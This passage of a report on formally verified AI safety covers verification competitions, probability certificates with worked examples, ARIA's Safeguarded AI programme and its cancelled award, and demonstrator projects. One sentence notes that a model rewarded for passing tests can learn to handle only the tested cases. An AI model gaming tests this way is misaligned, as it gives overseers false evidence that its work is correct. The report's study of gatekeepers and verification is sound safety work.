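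*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 such tools on 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest accounted for only 18 tasks, so the overall success rate is weak evidence of performance on networks of that size. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The previous year's competition ranked only seven tools, and α,β-CROWN won that one too (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

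Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Users of these verifiers generally have to trust the whole tool, whereas Lean users have to trust only its kernel. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks use rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the rounding.

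A correct proof about a network may not show whether the whole system is safe. One of the competition's oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, has 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The benchmark's tasks check the advice for given ranges of positions and speeds. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how they move and how the pilot responds.

### Proofs about a network in a loop

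A controller works in a loop in which its output changes the physical system and the system's new state becomes its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that verify such loops by calculating all the states the system could reach.

One of the 12 benchmarks is again about avoiding collisions. Nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay out of a near-collision zone for ten seconds. A tool called CORA checked four initial rates of descent. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved the aircraft safe at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, CORA proved the aircraft safe only at 19.5. A proof that assumes a typical pilot can therefore fail under Knightian uncertainty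 about the pilot's choices.

These benchmarks contain no probabilities. Any disturbance has a fixed maximum size, so a tool may be able to prove that failure is impossible. When disturbances are random and occasionally large, failure is usually possible, and engineers need a bound on its probability.

### A certificate for a random walk

A supermartingale certificate can prove a bound on the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state, without following every possible future. It gives each state a score that is high where the system is unsafe and doesn't rise, on average, from one step to the next.

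Suppose the pressure in a tank starts at 0. Each second it goes up one unit with probability 0.25 or down one unit with probability 0.75, and it is unsafe at 10. Let the score at pressure $x$ be $3^x$. The average score one second later is

$$0.25\times 3^{x+1}+0.75\times 3^{x-1}=0.75\times 3^x+0.25\times 3^x=3^x$$

so the score is constant in expectation. It starts at $3^0=1$ and would be $3^{10}=59{,}049$ at the unsafe pressure. Now imagine many runs, each of which stops if it reaches 10. If a share $p$ of them ever get there, they alone contribute $59{,}049\,p$ to the average score. No score is negative and the average can't exceed 1, so

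$$p\le 3^{-10}\approx 1.7\text{ in }100{,}000$$

This bound is well below a limit of $10^{-4}$, and it holds however long the system runs. Testers would need about 180,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident of the same bound, and their result would cover only the length of those runs.

But if the true upward probability is 0.3, the chance of ever reaching 10 is $(0.3/0.7)^{10}$, or about 2 in 10,000, which is above the limit. The proof was valid for its model, but the model's upward probability was five percentage points too low, so the true risk is about 12 times the risk under the model.

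If engineers know only that the upward probability is at most 0.3, they can use the score $(7/3)^x$, which doesn't rise on average for any probability in that range. The proved bound becomes 2 in 10,000, so the system correctly fails its specification. The engineers could measure the upward probability more precisely, since any value below about 0.285 would meet the specification. Or they could strengthen the tank so that it is unsafe only at 11, which would lower the bound to about 9 in 100,000.

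### Training a network to be the certificate

The score for this walk is easy to guess. For a robot with complicated physics it isn't, so researchers train a neural network to produce the score, which makes it a neural certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use certificates for tasks in which a system has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. The score $V$ has to meet four conditions:

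- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
- It is at least $\lambda$ wherever the system is unsafe, for some $\lambda$ greater than 1.
- Outside the goal, it falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, as long as it is no higher than $\lambda$.

The system then reaches its goal safely with probability at least $1-1/\lambda$. To limit failures to 1 in 10,000, the score in the unsafe region must be at least 10,000 times the highest starting score. Žikelić and colleagues also proved a tighter bound, which takes into account that the system needs many steps to reach danger and that the score tends to fall at each step. In one of their calculations, a $\lambda$ of 100 limits failures to 0.13% instead of 1%.

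Usually, the network first learns from sampled states, and then a verifier checks the conditions everywhere and returns any counterexamples as new training data. The check often takes the most computation. A simple method is to test each point on a fine grid and prove that the score can't change much between points. With 100 grid points per state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with 12 needs $10^{24}$.

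Tools from the neural network competition can help with the check. Ladner and colleagues include 12 tasks that combine a certificate, a controller and the physics in a single network. The verifier has to show that a system in a safe state will always remain in a safe state. The tasks have two to six state variables and no random disturbances.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on an agent that moves through nine rooms under random disturbances and must not touch the walls. A controller trained on the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and they couldn't certify it, so they split the route into subtasks, each with its own controller and certificate. They found a certified path of three subtasks. For six of the subtasks they tried, the proved chance of success was between 57.7% and 75.1%.

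These bounds are weak, and they get weaker when subtasks are chained. Two of the subtasks have bounds of 75.1% and 71.4%, so a route through both has a guarantee of only 54%. In the plotted runs, the agent on the certified path never touched a wall, which suggests that the true chance of success is much higher than the bounds.

### Certificates for hardware and longer tasks

Neural certificates have done best on systems that contain no neural network. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA supported, used them to verify digital circuits. One example is a buffer that must keep becoming full and becoming empty for ever. To prove that it keeps filling, a neural network gives each state a score that never rises and that falls with each step the buffer takes without becoming full. The score can't fall for ever, so the buffer must eventually fill.

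Given five hours per task, this method solved 180 of 194 tasks from ten designs. The best commercial tool solved 156. The method solved none of the ten tasks for a video controller, because training got stuck. On all but four tasks, the first trained network sent to the checker passed. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. The guarantees are certain rather than probabilistic, because a circuit model has no random disturbances.

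Two 2025 papers extend certificates to more kinds of specification. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* introduces a certificate that gives both upper and lower bounds on the probability that a system meets a temporal logic requirement, for example that a robot keeps returning to its charger. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* covers similar requirements and any distribution of random noise, but only for systems and controllers described by polynomials, which excludes most neural controllers. The method is also incomplete, so a safe system may have no certificate of the required form.

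A system with even a tiny constant chance of failure each second is certain to fail eventually, so no certificate could give it a useful bound for unlimited time. A bound for a single hour might be good enough, though. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows the score to change over time and gives bounds for both limited and unlimited periods.

Existing neural controllers often fail certification, and developers learn little from the failure about how to improve them. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore covers training the controller and its certificate together, for systems that change continuously and randomly.

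### How large the certified systems are

Among the loops that Sasaki and colleagues report CORA verifying, the largest is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor climbs to the right height within five seconds from any starting state in a given range. CORA couldn't verify a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four state variables. Simulated runs of the manoeuvre looked stable, but over 40 seconds the calculated set of reachable states grew too large to prove anything.

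| System | State variables | Neural network | Period covered | Proved result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rooms | 2 | Controller and certificate | Unlimited | Success at least 57.7% to 75.1% of the time on six subtasks |
| Digital circuits | Varies | Certificate only, hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons | Unlimited | Certain, for 180 of 194 tasks |
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | Controller, five layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | Certain |
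| Quadrotor | 12 | Controller, three layers of 64 neurons | 5 seconds | Certain |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Controller, two layers of 256 neurons | 40 seconds | None from CORA |

"Certain" here means that the system can't break the specification if the model is correct. Only the nine-rooms result is a probability bound for a system with both random disturbances and a neural controller, and that system has just two state variables.

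### Power grids

Faults in a national power grid can spread within seconds across thousands of connected generators, lines and substations. One benchmark in the neural network verification competition uses networks that predict how to run a grid for a given demand. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier checks whether a prediction could break limits on power flow, generation or voltage by more than a set tolerance. The networks have up to 402 inputs and 680,000 parameters. This is a useful check on a planning tool, but it covers only one moment at a time and doesn't model faults or probabilities.

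Engineers may be able to verify a grid in parts. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) develops the mathematics for this. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For example, one tank might guarantee an outflow of at most 5 litres a minute if its inflow is at most 5, and the next tank might be guaranteed not to overflow if its inflow is at most 5. To prove that the connected tanks are safe, engineers need only check that each tank's guarantee satisfies the next tank's assumption. Capucci and Myers apply the same idea to systems with randomness and feedback, but leave practical tools to future work.

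Splitting a system also makes the requirement for each part stricter. If a grid has 1,000 parts and the failure of any one is unacceptable, a simple way to keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000 is to prove a bound of 1 in 10 million for each part. Some parts may have no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note this problem for AI components and cite methods for deriving each part's required guarantees from the whole system's specification.

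### Language models and agents

Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than ten million times as many as the quadrotor's controller. But because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, a verifier can bound some properties of the model's answers without analysing the network's internals.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that does this one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible responses and tracks how much probability it hasn't explored. If the safe responses found so far add up to 90% and the unsafe ones to 2%, the other 8% could all be unsafe, so the probability of an unsafe response is between 2% and 10%. Knowing how much is unexplored is V8, and counting all of it as unsafe gives a V9 bound. In tests on three safety tasks and five open-weight models, the verifier certified more prompts as risky than a sampling-based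 one did, with less computation.

The bound applies only to one prompt, and users can write any number of others. The property must also be one a program can check in the text. The verifier has no world model, so it can't bound the chance that someone is harmed after following the advice.

For AI agents that use tools, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) combines proofs with test data. Engineers first measure how often each tool fails, for example how often a program that removes personal details misses one. If that program makes no mistakes in 3,000 representative tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The verifier then uses these rates and the logic of what the agent did to calculate the highest possible probability of breaking a rule.

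The calculation is sound, but its starting figures come from tests. It also assumes that tools fail independently of what an attacker does, which is a strong assumption because an attacker will look for inputs on which a tool fails. The paper suggests justifying this assumption by using tools that are robust to the changes an attacker could make.

Weaker methods are often the only ones that work on larger networks. NNV, which entered both competitions, can use conformal prediction, which runs a network on random inputs and gives a range that should contain its output for most new inputs of the same kind. This is closest to V8, because it estimates how often outputs fall outside the range, but the estimate may not hold for inputs chosen by an attacker. SobolBox, which also entered the neural network competition, spreads its test inputs evenly and then searches where the outputs are most extreme,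 which is roughly V7. Its developer calls its claims that a network is safe "high-confidence but unsound".

### ARIA's target and the grades

The nine-rooms agent comes closest to ARIA's target of a certified controller that beats uncertified ones. Its probability bounds are proved, and it avoided the walls that an uncertified controller sometimes hit. But its task is a toy problem, and the bounds allow failure rates thousands of times higher than 1 in 10,000.

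Some evidence suggests that certification reduces performance. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One correctly classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs and is provably robust to very small changes on 66.0%. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95%. With changes four times as large, the figures for a similar certified network fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

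Controllers may be easier to certify than image classifiers because they usually have far fewer inputs. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify one trained for robustness. This difference supports ARIA's plan to train systems so that proofs are easier to find, but doesn't show which controller performs better.

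At the end of 2025, proofs about networks alone and about small control loops without randomness were at the prototype grade, because several tools were available for others to run. Probability bounds for systems with random disturbances and neural controllers were at the benchmark grade. Both grades are unchanged in December 2026. Newer certificates cover more kinds of systems and specifications, but no V9 bound yet exists for a neural controller on anything as complex as a power grid. Bounds on language models' answers are also at the benchmark grade, but they cover only the text, not its effects.

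## Funded research teams and changes of plan

ARIA planned to pay £18 million for a single organisation to train high-performance controllers with proved bounds on failure, among other tasks. It cancelled the award in November 2025, before choosing a winner, and has also changed the rest of its Safeguarded AI programme. Controllers with such bounds are still at the benchmark grade. Because a grant shows only that a funder thought a problem worth paying for, it is fairer to judge an award by what its team has produced.

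### What ARIA's money has bought

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million. It started in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027.

According to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*, ARIA's theory grants there included £682,000 for Sam Staton to study how statistical models fit together and £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's SAINT, a project on certificates for autonomous AI systems. Nobuko Yoshida received £85,000 for work on protocols between components that behave unpredictably. In August 2026, ARIA listed Yoshida's project as closed and the other two as active. ARIA's 22 theory teams have produced ULTIMATE and new mathematics for certificates and for combining models, but not yet the common language that ARIA asked them to define.

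ARIA wanted software developers to turn that language into a working tool. In its February 2025 call, it offered £14.2 million for infrastructure and user interfaces, and expected to fund three to six teams. The infrastructure would store models and specifications, track changes to them and check several kinds of proof, including Lean proofs and neural certificates. It would also let AI agents submit a neural controller for verification and get a counterexample if it failed. The interfaces would help people write and audit models, and notice when new observations no longer fit them.

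ARIA scheduled this work to start in June 2025 and planned to decide in June 2026 whether each team should continue. In the first year, infrastructure teams only had to show that they could collect and define the requirements for the software, and interface teams only had to design and test a small set of interfaces. Passing would be good evidence that an infrastructure team knew what to build, but not that it could build the software. ARIA doesn't give the results of the June 2026 decisions on its programme page. In November 2026, ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit.

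ARIA also offered £3.4 million for social science research, according to its tender notice. People have to decide whether the limit on the probability of harm should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and whose opinions count in that decision. ARIA chose six teams. Markus Brill at Warwick is studying how to combine different people's preferences about safety, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on public deliberation about specifications. Researchers at Birmingham and at CISPA, a German security institute, are studying how to verify an AI system's safety while keeping sensitive information private. The other projects are about AI that follows the law, formal models of society, and the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI.

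The privacy project addresses a practical problem with proofs. Ammann points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. A company may be unwilling to reveal enough about its system to show this. ARIA describes what the six teams will explore but lists no results.

In the machine-learning area, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the £18 million award, but not to build anything.

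ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling after the cancellation, but it is hard to tell how the money was used. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. If it also spent everything it offered for infrastructure, interfaces and social science, these sums and the £18 million add up to £57.6 million. That would leave £1.4 million of the original budget for all the theory projects, the first machine-learning phase and nine teams that studied possible applications. Oxford's three theory projects alone cost £1.0 million, so some of the sums must overlap, unless ARIA spent less than it offered or exceeded the original budget.

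### How the plan changed

In its June 2025 call for the machine-learning award, ARIA required the winner to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to make sure that decisions about its AI served humanity. For-profit companies and universities couldn't host the work themselves, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The winner would spend 2026 and 2027 on all four machine-learning objectives: world-modelling, coherent reasoning, safety guarantees and policy training.

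Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA was due to notify applicants on 17 November. On 28 November it published an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), which explained that ARIA had stopped the selection. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the capabilities that the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not select nobody, and quickly agreed when its chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

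The tooling area, originally meant to support the control of physical systems, then expanded. Dalrymple wanted it also to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people can audit. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

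Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the toolkit. A model rewarded for writing code that passes tests can learn to handle only the cases that the tests cover. A proof checker is harder to cheat because the proof has to cover every case. Models trained this way would become better at proofs, which would make the toolkit more useful.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications area, in which a few teams would have built deployable products for physical systems. ARIA had wanted these products to show a safer way to provide access to advanced AI, by giving customers narrow systems with guarantees instead of a general-purpose chatbot. It had assumed that companies might decide not to make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but now considers that assumption false. That is a good reason to doubt that the products would have changed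 how companies release AI, but it has little bearing on whether a certified controller for a power grid is possible or useful. ARIA let the projects already under way finish and considered extending a few.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in the spring, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve for three years, with a possible extension of two. Dalrymple had served for almost three, so the handover is weak evidence of any disagreement about the plan. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February. Her experience suits the move towards cybersecurity, but ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning award before she arrived.

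Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives the programme a different purpose. The 2024 version was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and wants the programme to make society more resilient instead. The same mathematics can serve both purposes, through gatekeepers that limit what an AI system can do or through verified software that limits the damage an attacker can do, even if the attacker's AI has no guarantees. Verified software can therefore help even if AI companies never adopt the framework, but it gives no guarantee about their AI.

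ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* describes its changes to AI programmes as bold revisions that stay true to the original intent. This is a fair description of Safeguarded AI's methods. Ammann still wants specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and still lists certified controllers with monitors and backups as a later application. But the programme's main aim is no longer to demonstrate a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI system may act.

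Progress will also be harder to judge against the new thesis. The 2024 version set a testable target for each area, while Ammann plans to keep revising what counts as an ambitious goal as AI improves. Revising the goals is sensible when AI is changing so fast, but it makes it easier to count whatever the teams achieve as success. Ammann may or may not open another call for applications in 2027.

The cancellations also broke links between the remaining parts. The June 2025 call contained a timetable in which the parts depended on one another:

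| Planned date | Milestone | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for infrastructure and interfaces | ARIA never created the organisation |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the physical applications to between two and four areas | ARIA had dropped this phase |
| September 2026 | Theory teams hand over the full definition of the common language | ARIA's programme page doesn't mention a handover |
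| August–September 2027 | Developers finish the software, and the machine-learning organisation takes over its maintenance | The software needs another maintainer |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or pilots | ARIA has funded cybersecurity projects instead |

Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends, but the open questions Ammann lists include how to maintain the software and govern its development once ARIA's funding stops.

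In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from the research area Dalrymple had proposed in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) to a newer one, Trust Everything, Everywhere. The cybersecurity awards followed. ARIA still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible settings for later demonstrations.

### Did the cancelled capabilities arrive by default?

A year of evidence now supports the forecast behind ARIA's decision, at least for proofs and translation. General-purpose models now translate theorems better than a model trained for that task, and one has nearly solved VERINA's proof task. If a new organisation had spent 2026 fine-tuning its own prover, general-purpose models would probably have overtaken that prover.

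The four objectives of the cancelled award went well beyond proofs and translation, though:

- World-modelling. PoE-World's models covered only two video games, and nobody has shown that experts could fully audit a machine-written model of a hospital or a power grid.
- Coherent reasoning. LawZero's Predictor is meant to do this, but LawZero lists no tests of a trained version.
- Safety guarantees. AI can find much harder proofs than in 2025, but proved probability bounds for neural controllers still cover only toy problems.
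- Policy training. The closest result to ARIA's target is still the agent in nine rooms, which dates from 2023.

Dalrymple claimed only that *many* of the capabilities would arrive by default, so this record doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests the forecast was too broad to justify cancelling all four objectives together. The interview's main evidence was a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showing that AI models could complete longer and longer software tasks. Writing a Lean proof is much like writing software, so the trend was a good guide to progress in proofs. It was a weaker guide to progress in certifying controllers, where the computation needed for the check can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Programming faster doesn't solve that problem, though a better programmer may find a cleverer method.

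The less favourable reading of the cancellation is that it removed the team from the objective with the most direct test. Researchers can check in simulation whether a learned controller has a valid bound and outperforms uncertified ones. Most of the programme's other aims are harder to check. For example, finding out whether a modelling language suits every domain, or whether society has become more resilient, takes much longer.

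This reading is also easy to overstate. Dalrymple already expected that ARIA would probably choose nobody, so the likely alternative to cancellation was a longer selection process with the same outcome. Some work on the problem also continues in SAINT and a Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates, both active in August 2026. Ammann wants the new infrastructure to store neural certificates and feed counterexamples back to the AI agents searching for certificates. The cancelled team would have had until the end of 2027, so there might be no certified grid controller in 2026 even if the team had gone ahead.

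Small theory grants cannot replace an £18 million engineering effort. Even if a general model could train a certified controller, someone would still have to build a realistic simulator, write the specification and compare the result with the best uncertified controllers. The application teams might have done this, but ARIA dropped their second phase within months of cancelling the machine-learning award. Together, the two decisions harmed this objective more than either would have alone.

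General progress also can't supply the kind of organisation ARIA wanted. The call excluded for-profit companies from hosting the work because ARIA doubted their governance and security. Under the new plan, many of the same capabilities come from frontier AI companies, and ARIA has no say in who controls them. A proof checker removes the need to trust those companies' proofs, but it doesn't limit who else can use their models or for what. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's success will also depend partly on whether frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

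ARIA's test for its own programmes is whether they seek something unlikely to be achieved without ARIA. By that test, it was right to stop funding better provers and translators, which many companies were already developing. The case for dropping policy training is much weaker. On the evidence so far, a smaller award for certified controllers alone would have been better than cancelling everything.

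An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would give a current general-purpose model a realistic power grid simulator, a specification with a failure limit of 1 in 10,000, and ordinary verification tools. The model would have to produce a controller that outperforms uncertified controllers, along with a V9 bound that a separate program can check. Specialists would attempt the task with the same computing budget.

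- If the general model succeeds with little expert help, ARIA was right about the capability, and the remaining problem is that nobody had been asked to use it.
- If only the specialists succeed, the cancellation probably delayed an achievable result.
- If both fail, the money might have bought useful research, but probably not a controller that met the target.

ARIA may already have the material for a cheaper test. In its call, it required applicants to propose a quantitative measure for each of the four objectives, score off-the-shelf tools on it, and predict how the scores would change over two years, given both their own work and general AI progress. ARIA could publish the measures, with the applicants' permission, and test today's models on them. A large rise in the scores for policy training would support Dalrymple's forecast. If scores had risen for proofs but barely for controllers,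 ARIA would have good reason to fund a new team before the programme ends.

### LawZero

Of the other funded groups, LawZero comes closest to pursuing the whole framework. Yoshua Bengio launched it as a non-profit in June 2025 with more than a dozen researchers and about $30 million in donations, a little more than ARIA's cancelled award. The donors included Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

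Scientist AI has counterparts to all three of the framework's components. Its causal hypotheses serve as a world model, a limit on the probability of harm serves as the specification, and the Predictor serves as the verifier by estimating whether an answer would break that limit. But however well the Predictor has been trained, it produces an estimate, not a proved bound.

LawZero has so far published a design, a safety theorem and experiments on existing language models. If it succeeds, it could supply the coherent reasoning that ARIA's award was meant to fund. It wouldn't address the lack of certified controllers, since it isn't trying to train any.

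### Funding for proofs

Most of the other money goes to proofs about mathematics or software. DARPA has two programmes of this kind besides TRACTOR. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is meant to let engineers keep proofs up to date as they change their software, without becoming experts in formal methods. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of projects like seL4, whose proofs took specialists many years. expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics) aims to develop an AI co-author that helps mathematicians break problems into useful lemmas and prove them. Neither programme aims to model an AI system's effects on the world.

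The AI for Math Fund announced $18 million for 29 projects in September 2025. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy runs the fund with money from the trading firm XTX Markets. The fund pays for tools, data sets and other shared resources that companies have less reason to give away. Gaps in Mathlib have repeatedly held provers back, so filling them could also help safety proofs, but only those that need the same mathematics.

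The Beneficial AI Foundation is linked to the whole framework through Max Tegmark, but its Signal Shot project is narrower. The project needs a model of attackers and of the Signal protocol, but not of society or the physical world.

Private investors have put much more into provers than ARIA has into its whole programme. Harmonic, which makes Aristotle, raised $120 million in November 2025, the month ARIA announced its cancellation. Axiom had raised $64 million that autumn. Both companies' provers are among the strongest in the field. Other companies have concentrated on software. Logical Intelligence has used its prover on production cryptography, and Theorem Labs has proved that translations between proof languages are correct.

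This investment supports ARIA's view that it no longer needed to pay for a prover. Companies can sell proofs to customers who already want correct software, and can show investors their progress on public benchmarks. Companies developing certified controllers cannot yet do either. A grid operator would first need an accurate model of the grid and a specification that its regulator accepts, and no company has an obvious reason to pay for both before anyone has shown that the controller works.

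## Demonstrator projects in real domains

Developers need a demonstrator to show customers that a certified controller works. For guaranteed-safe AI, a demonstrator combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier on a real task, with an AI system that acts only when the verifier approves. Developers also have to compare the result with current practice. Under ARIA's August 2024 call for application projects, the new system should improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness.

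### A worked example

Suppose an AI system orders a drug for a hospital, and the hospital wants the chance of running out before the next delivery to stay below 1%. A demonstrator would need five things:

- A world model. Patients need doses at random times, independently of one another. The average need between deliveries is somewhere from 90 to 110 doses, but nobody knows where in that range.
- A specification. The chance of needing more doses than the hospital has must be below 1%.
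- A verifier. It calculates the highest chance of running out for any average in the range. With 120 doses in stock this is about 16%, so the verifier rejects the AI's plan. With 135 it is just under 1%.
- A gate. The ordering system carries out the AI's plan only if the verifier approves it, and otherwise follows the hospital's usual rule.
- A comparison. Over many months, the hospital has both fewer shortages and lower costs than it had with the usual rule alone.

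The comparison is a hard test because any hospital can reduce shortages by holding more stock, or lower costs by holding less. To improve on both, the AI has to forecast demand more accurately or time its orders better.

### What ARIA's first phase asked for

ARIA offered £5.4 million for a first phase of 12 to 15 months, expecting to fund about ten teams, and eventually chose nine. The teams had to find out what customers needed, collect data or simulators, design tests, and write models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, but they didn't have to build a demonstrator. Each team also had to produce a series of test problems, from simple to complex. According to ARIA's tender notice, the specifications would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme.

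The demonstrators belonged to the second phase, in which two to four teams would have shared about £8 million. Each team would have built a proof of concept and then a deployable product, using tools from the rest of the programme. ARIA hoped an operator would be using one of these products by 2028. In early 2026 it dropped the second phase, which was the part of the programme that would have combined the three components.

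ARIA had also chosen relatively favourable conditions. It wanted domains where scientists already understood the basic processes, small initial errors wouldn't ruin the predictions, and an existing method offered a baseline. The main difficulty was meant to be the number of components. These conditions are sensible for a first attempt, but success under them would provide little evidence about economies or general-purpose assistants, where the science is much less settled.

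### Drug supplies, driving and business processes

The start-up HASH's SAILS project focused on drug supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people working in them, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses of the framework. HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is roughly what the first phase required, but ARIA doesn't report a proved guarantee or a comparison with existing methods.

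SAILS aims to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. A specification would have to define what happens when these aims conflict, for example when a rarely used drug is expensive to keep in stock. In its call, ARIA suggested basing specifications for drug supplies on public health rather than profits, but the companies paying for the product might choose differently.

The University of York received £460,000 for SAFER-ADS, a project on autonomous driving. The university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) explains that the team would simulate real driving situations and study how safety arguments change as AI takes on a larger role. Engineers have some experience of arguing that a narrow component, such as one that recognises objects, is safe enough. This is harder for a frontier model that also interprets the scene or decides what to do, because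 it can go wrong in many more ways.

SAFER-ADS planned to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The case was meant to fit existing automotive standards and regulation, which should make it more useful to carmakers. But a safety case can rest on tests and expert judgment, so it isn't necessarily a guarantee in the framework's sense. York's announcement describes the project's aims but includes no results.

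Two of the nine projects are at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes one of them, BPAI, a project on AI systems that help run business processes. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker lead it. They planned to represent the processes as probabilistic models and analyse them with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

Suppose an AI system decides 80% of an insurer's claims and wrongly approves 1% of those, while clerks decide the rest and wrongly approve 0.5%. Overall, the insurer wrongly approves 0.9% of claims. A model checker can do the same kind of calculation for a process with many steps, where claims may go back several times for more information. The result depends on the two error rates, which someone has to measure and which may change when fraudsters learn how the AI decides.

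BPAI's plan includes a model, safety benchmarks and a verifier, which together would cover nearly all of the framework. But the Oxford announcement lists only aims, and a tool that analyses an AI system in advance is not yet a gate that can stop the system from acting.

Other projects in the group covered energy use in mobile networks (Net AI), ageing infrastructure (Mind Foundry with the engineering firm WSP) and biopharmaceutical manufacturing (the University of Birmingham).

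### A learned controller for 1,000 homes

SAGEflex, the second Oxford project, has published more technical detail. It is about home batteries, heat pumps and other small devices at the edge of the power grid. Together, these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations, but there are too many of them for one control room to direct. The project's leader, Thomas Morstyn, says the lack of rigorous safeguards is the main reason the industry hasn't adopted AI for this job.

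The PSAL Oxford research group's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists a training method called GradMAP as one of two key outputs. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested the method on a simulation of 1,000 homes connected to a standard test network. Each home has one battery, heat pump or generator, and a small neural network that sets the device's power every 15 minutes. The neural network receives only local information, such as the electricity price, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at the home, and doesn't communicate with the other homes.

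The homes still affect one another through the wires. If too many generators run at once, for example, the voltage rises above its limit. GradMAP teaches the neural networks to avoid this in four steps:

1. A simulator runs 500 days at a time, using real data on household demand, sunshine, temperature and prices.
2. A physical model of the wires calculates the voltages, and how each would change if a home used slightly more or less power.
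3. The neural networks adjust their decisions to lower costs and reduce violations. Step 2 takes a lot of computation, so the method reuses its results for up to 80 adjustments, and discourages decisions that move too far from the ones it started with.
4. If violations continue, the training program raises the penalty for them and repeats the process.

Training the neural networks took 15 minutes on one workstation. Zhou and colleagues then tested them on a month that wasn't used in training. Operating costs were about 12% lower than in a simple baseline, where batteries stayed idle, heat pumps held a constant temperature and generators always ran at full power.

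The voltage results were weaker. The specification limits voltage to 5% above normal, but on one test day, neural networks trained without a penalty for violations let it reach 8.6% above. Training with the penalty removed about three quarters of the excess, though the peak of 6.0% still violated the specification. The penalty also raised the day's cost by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724.

The controller had one violation in the 31-day test. If the chance of a violation on any given day were below 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing one in 31 days would be at most about 0.3%, so a bound that low is unlikely to be provable for this version of the controller.

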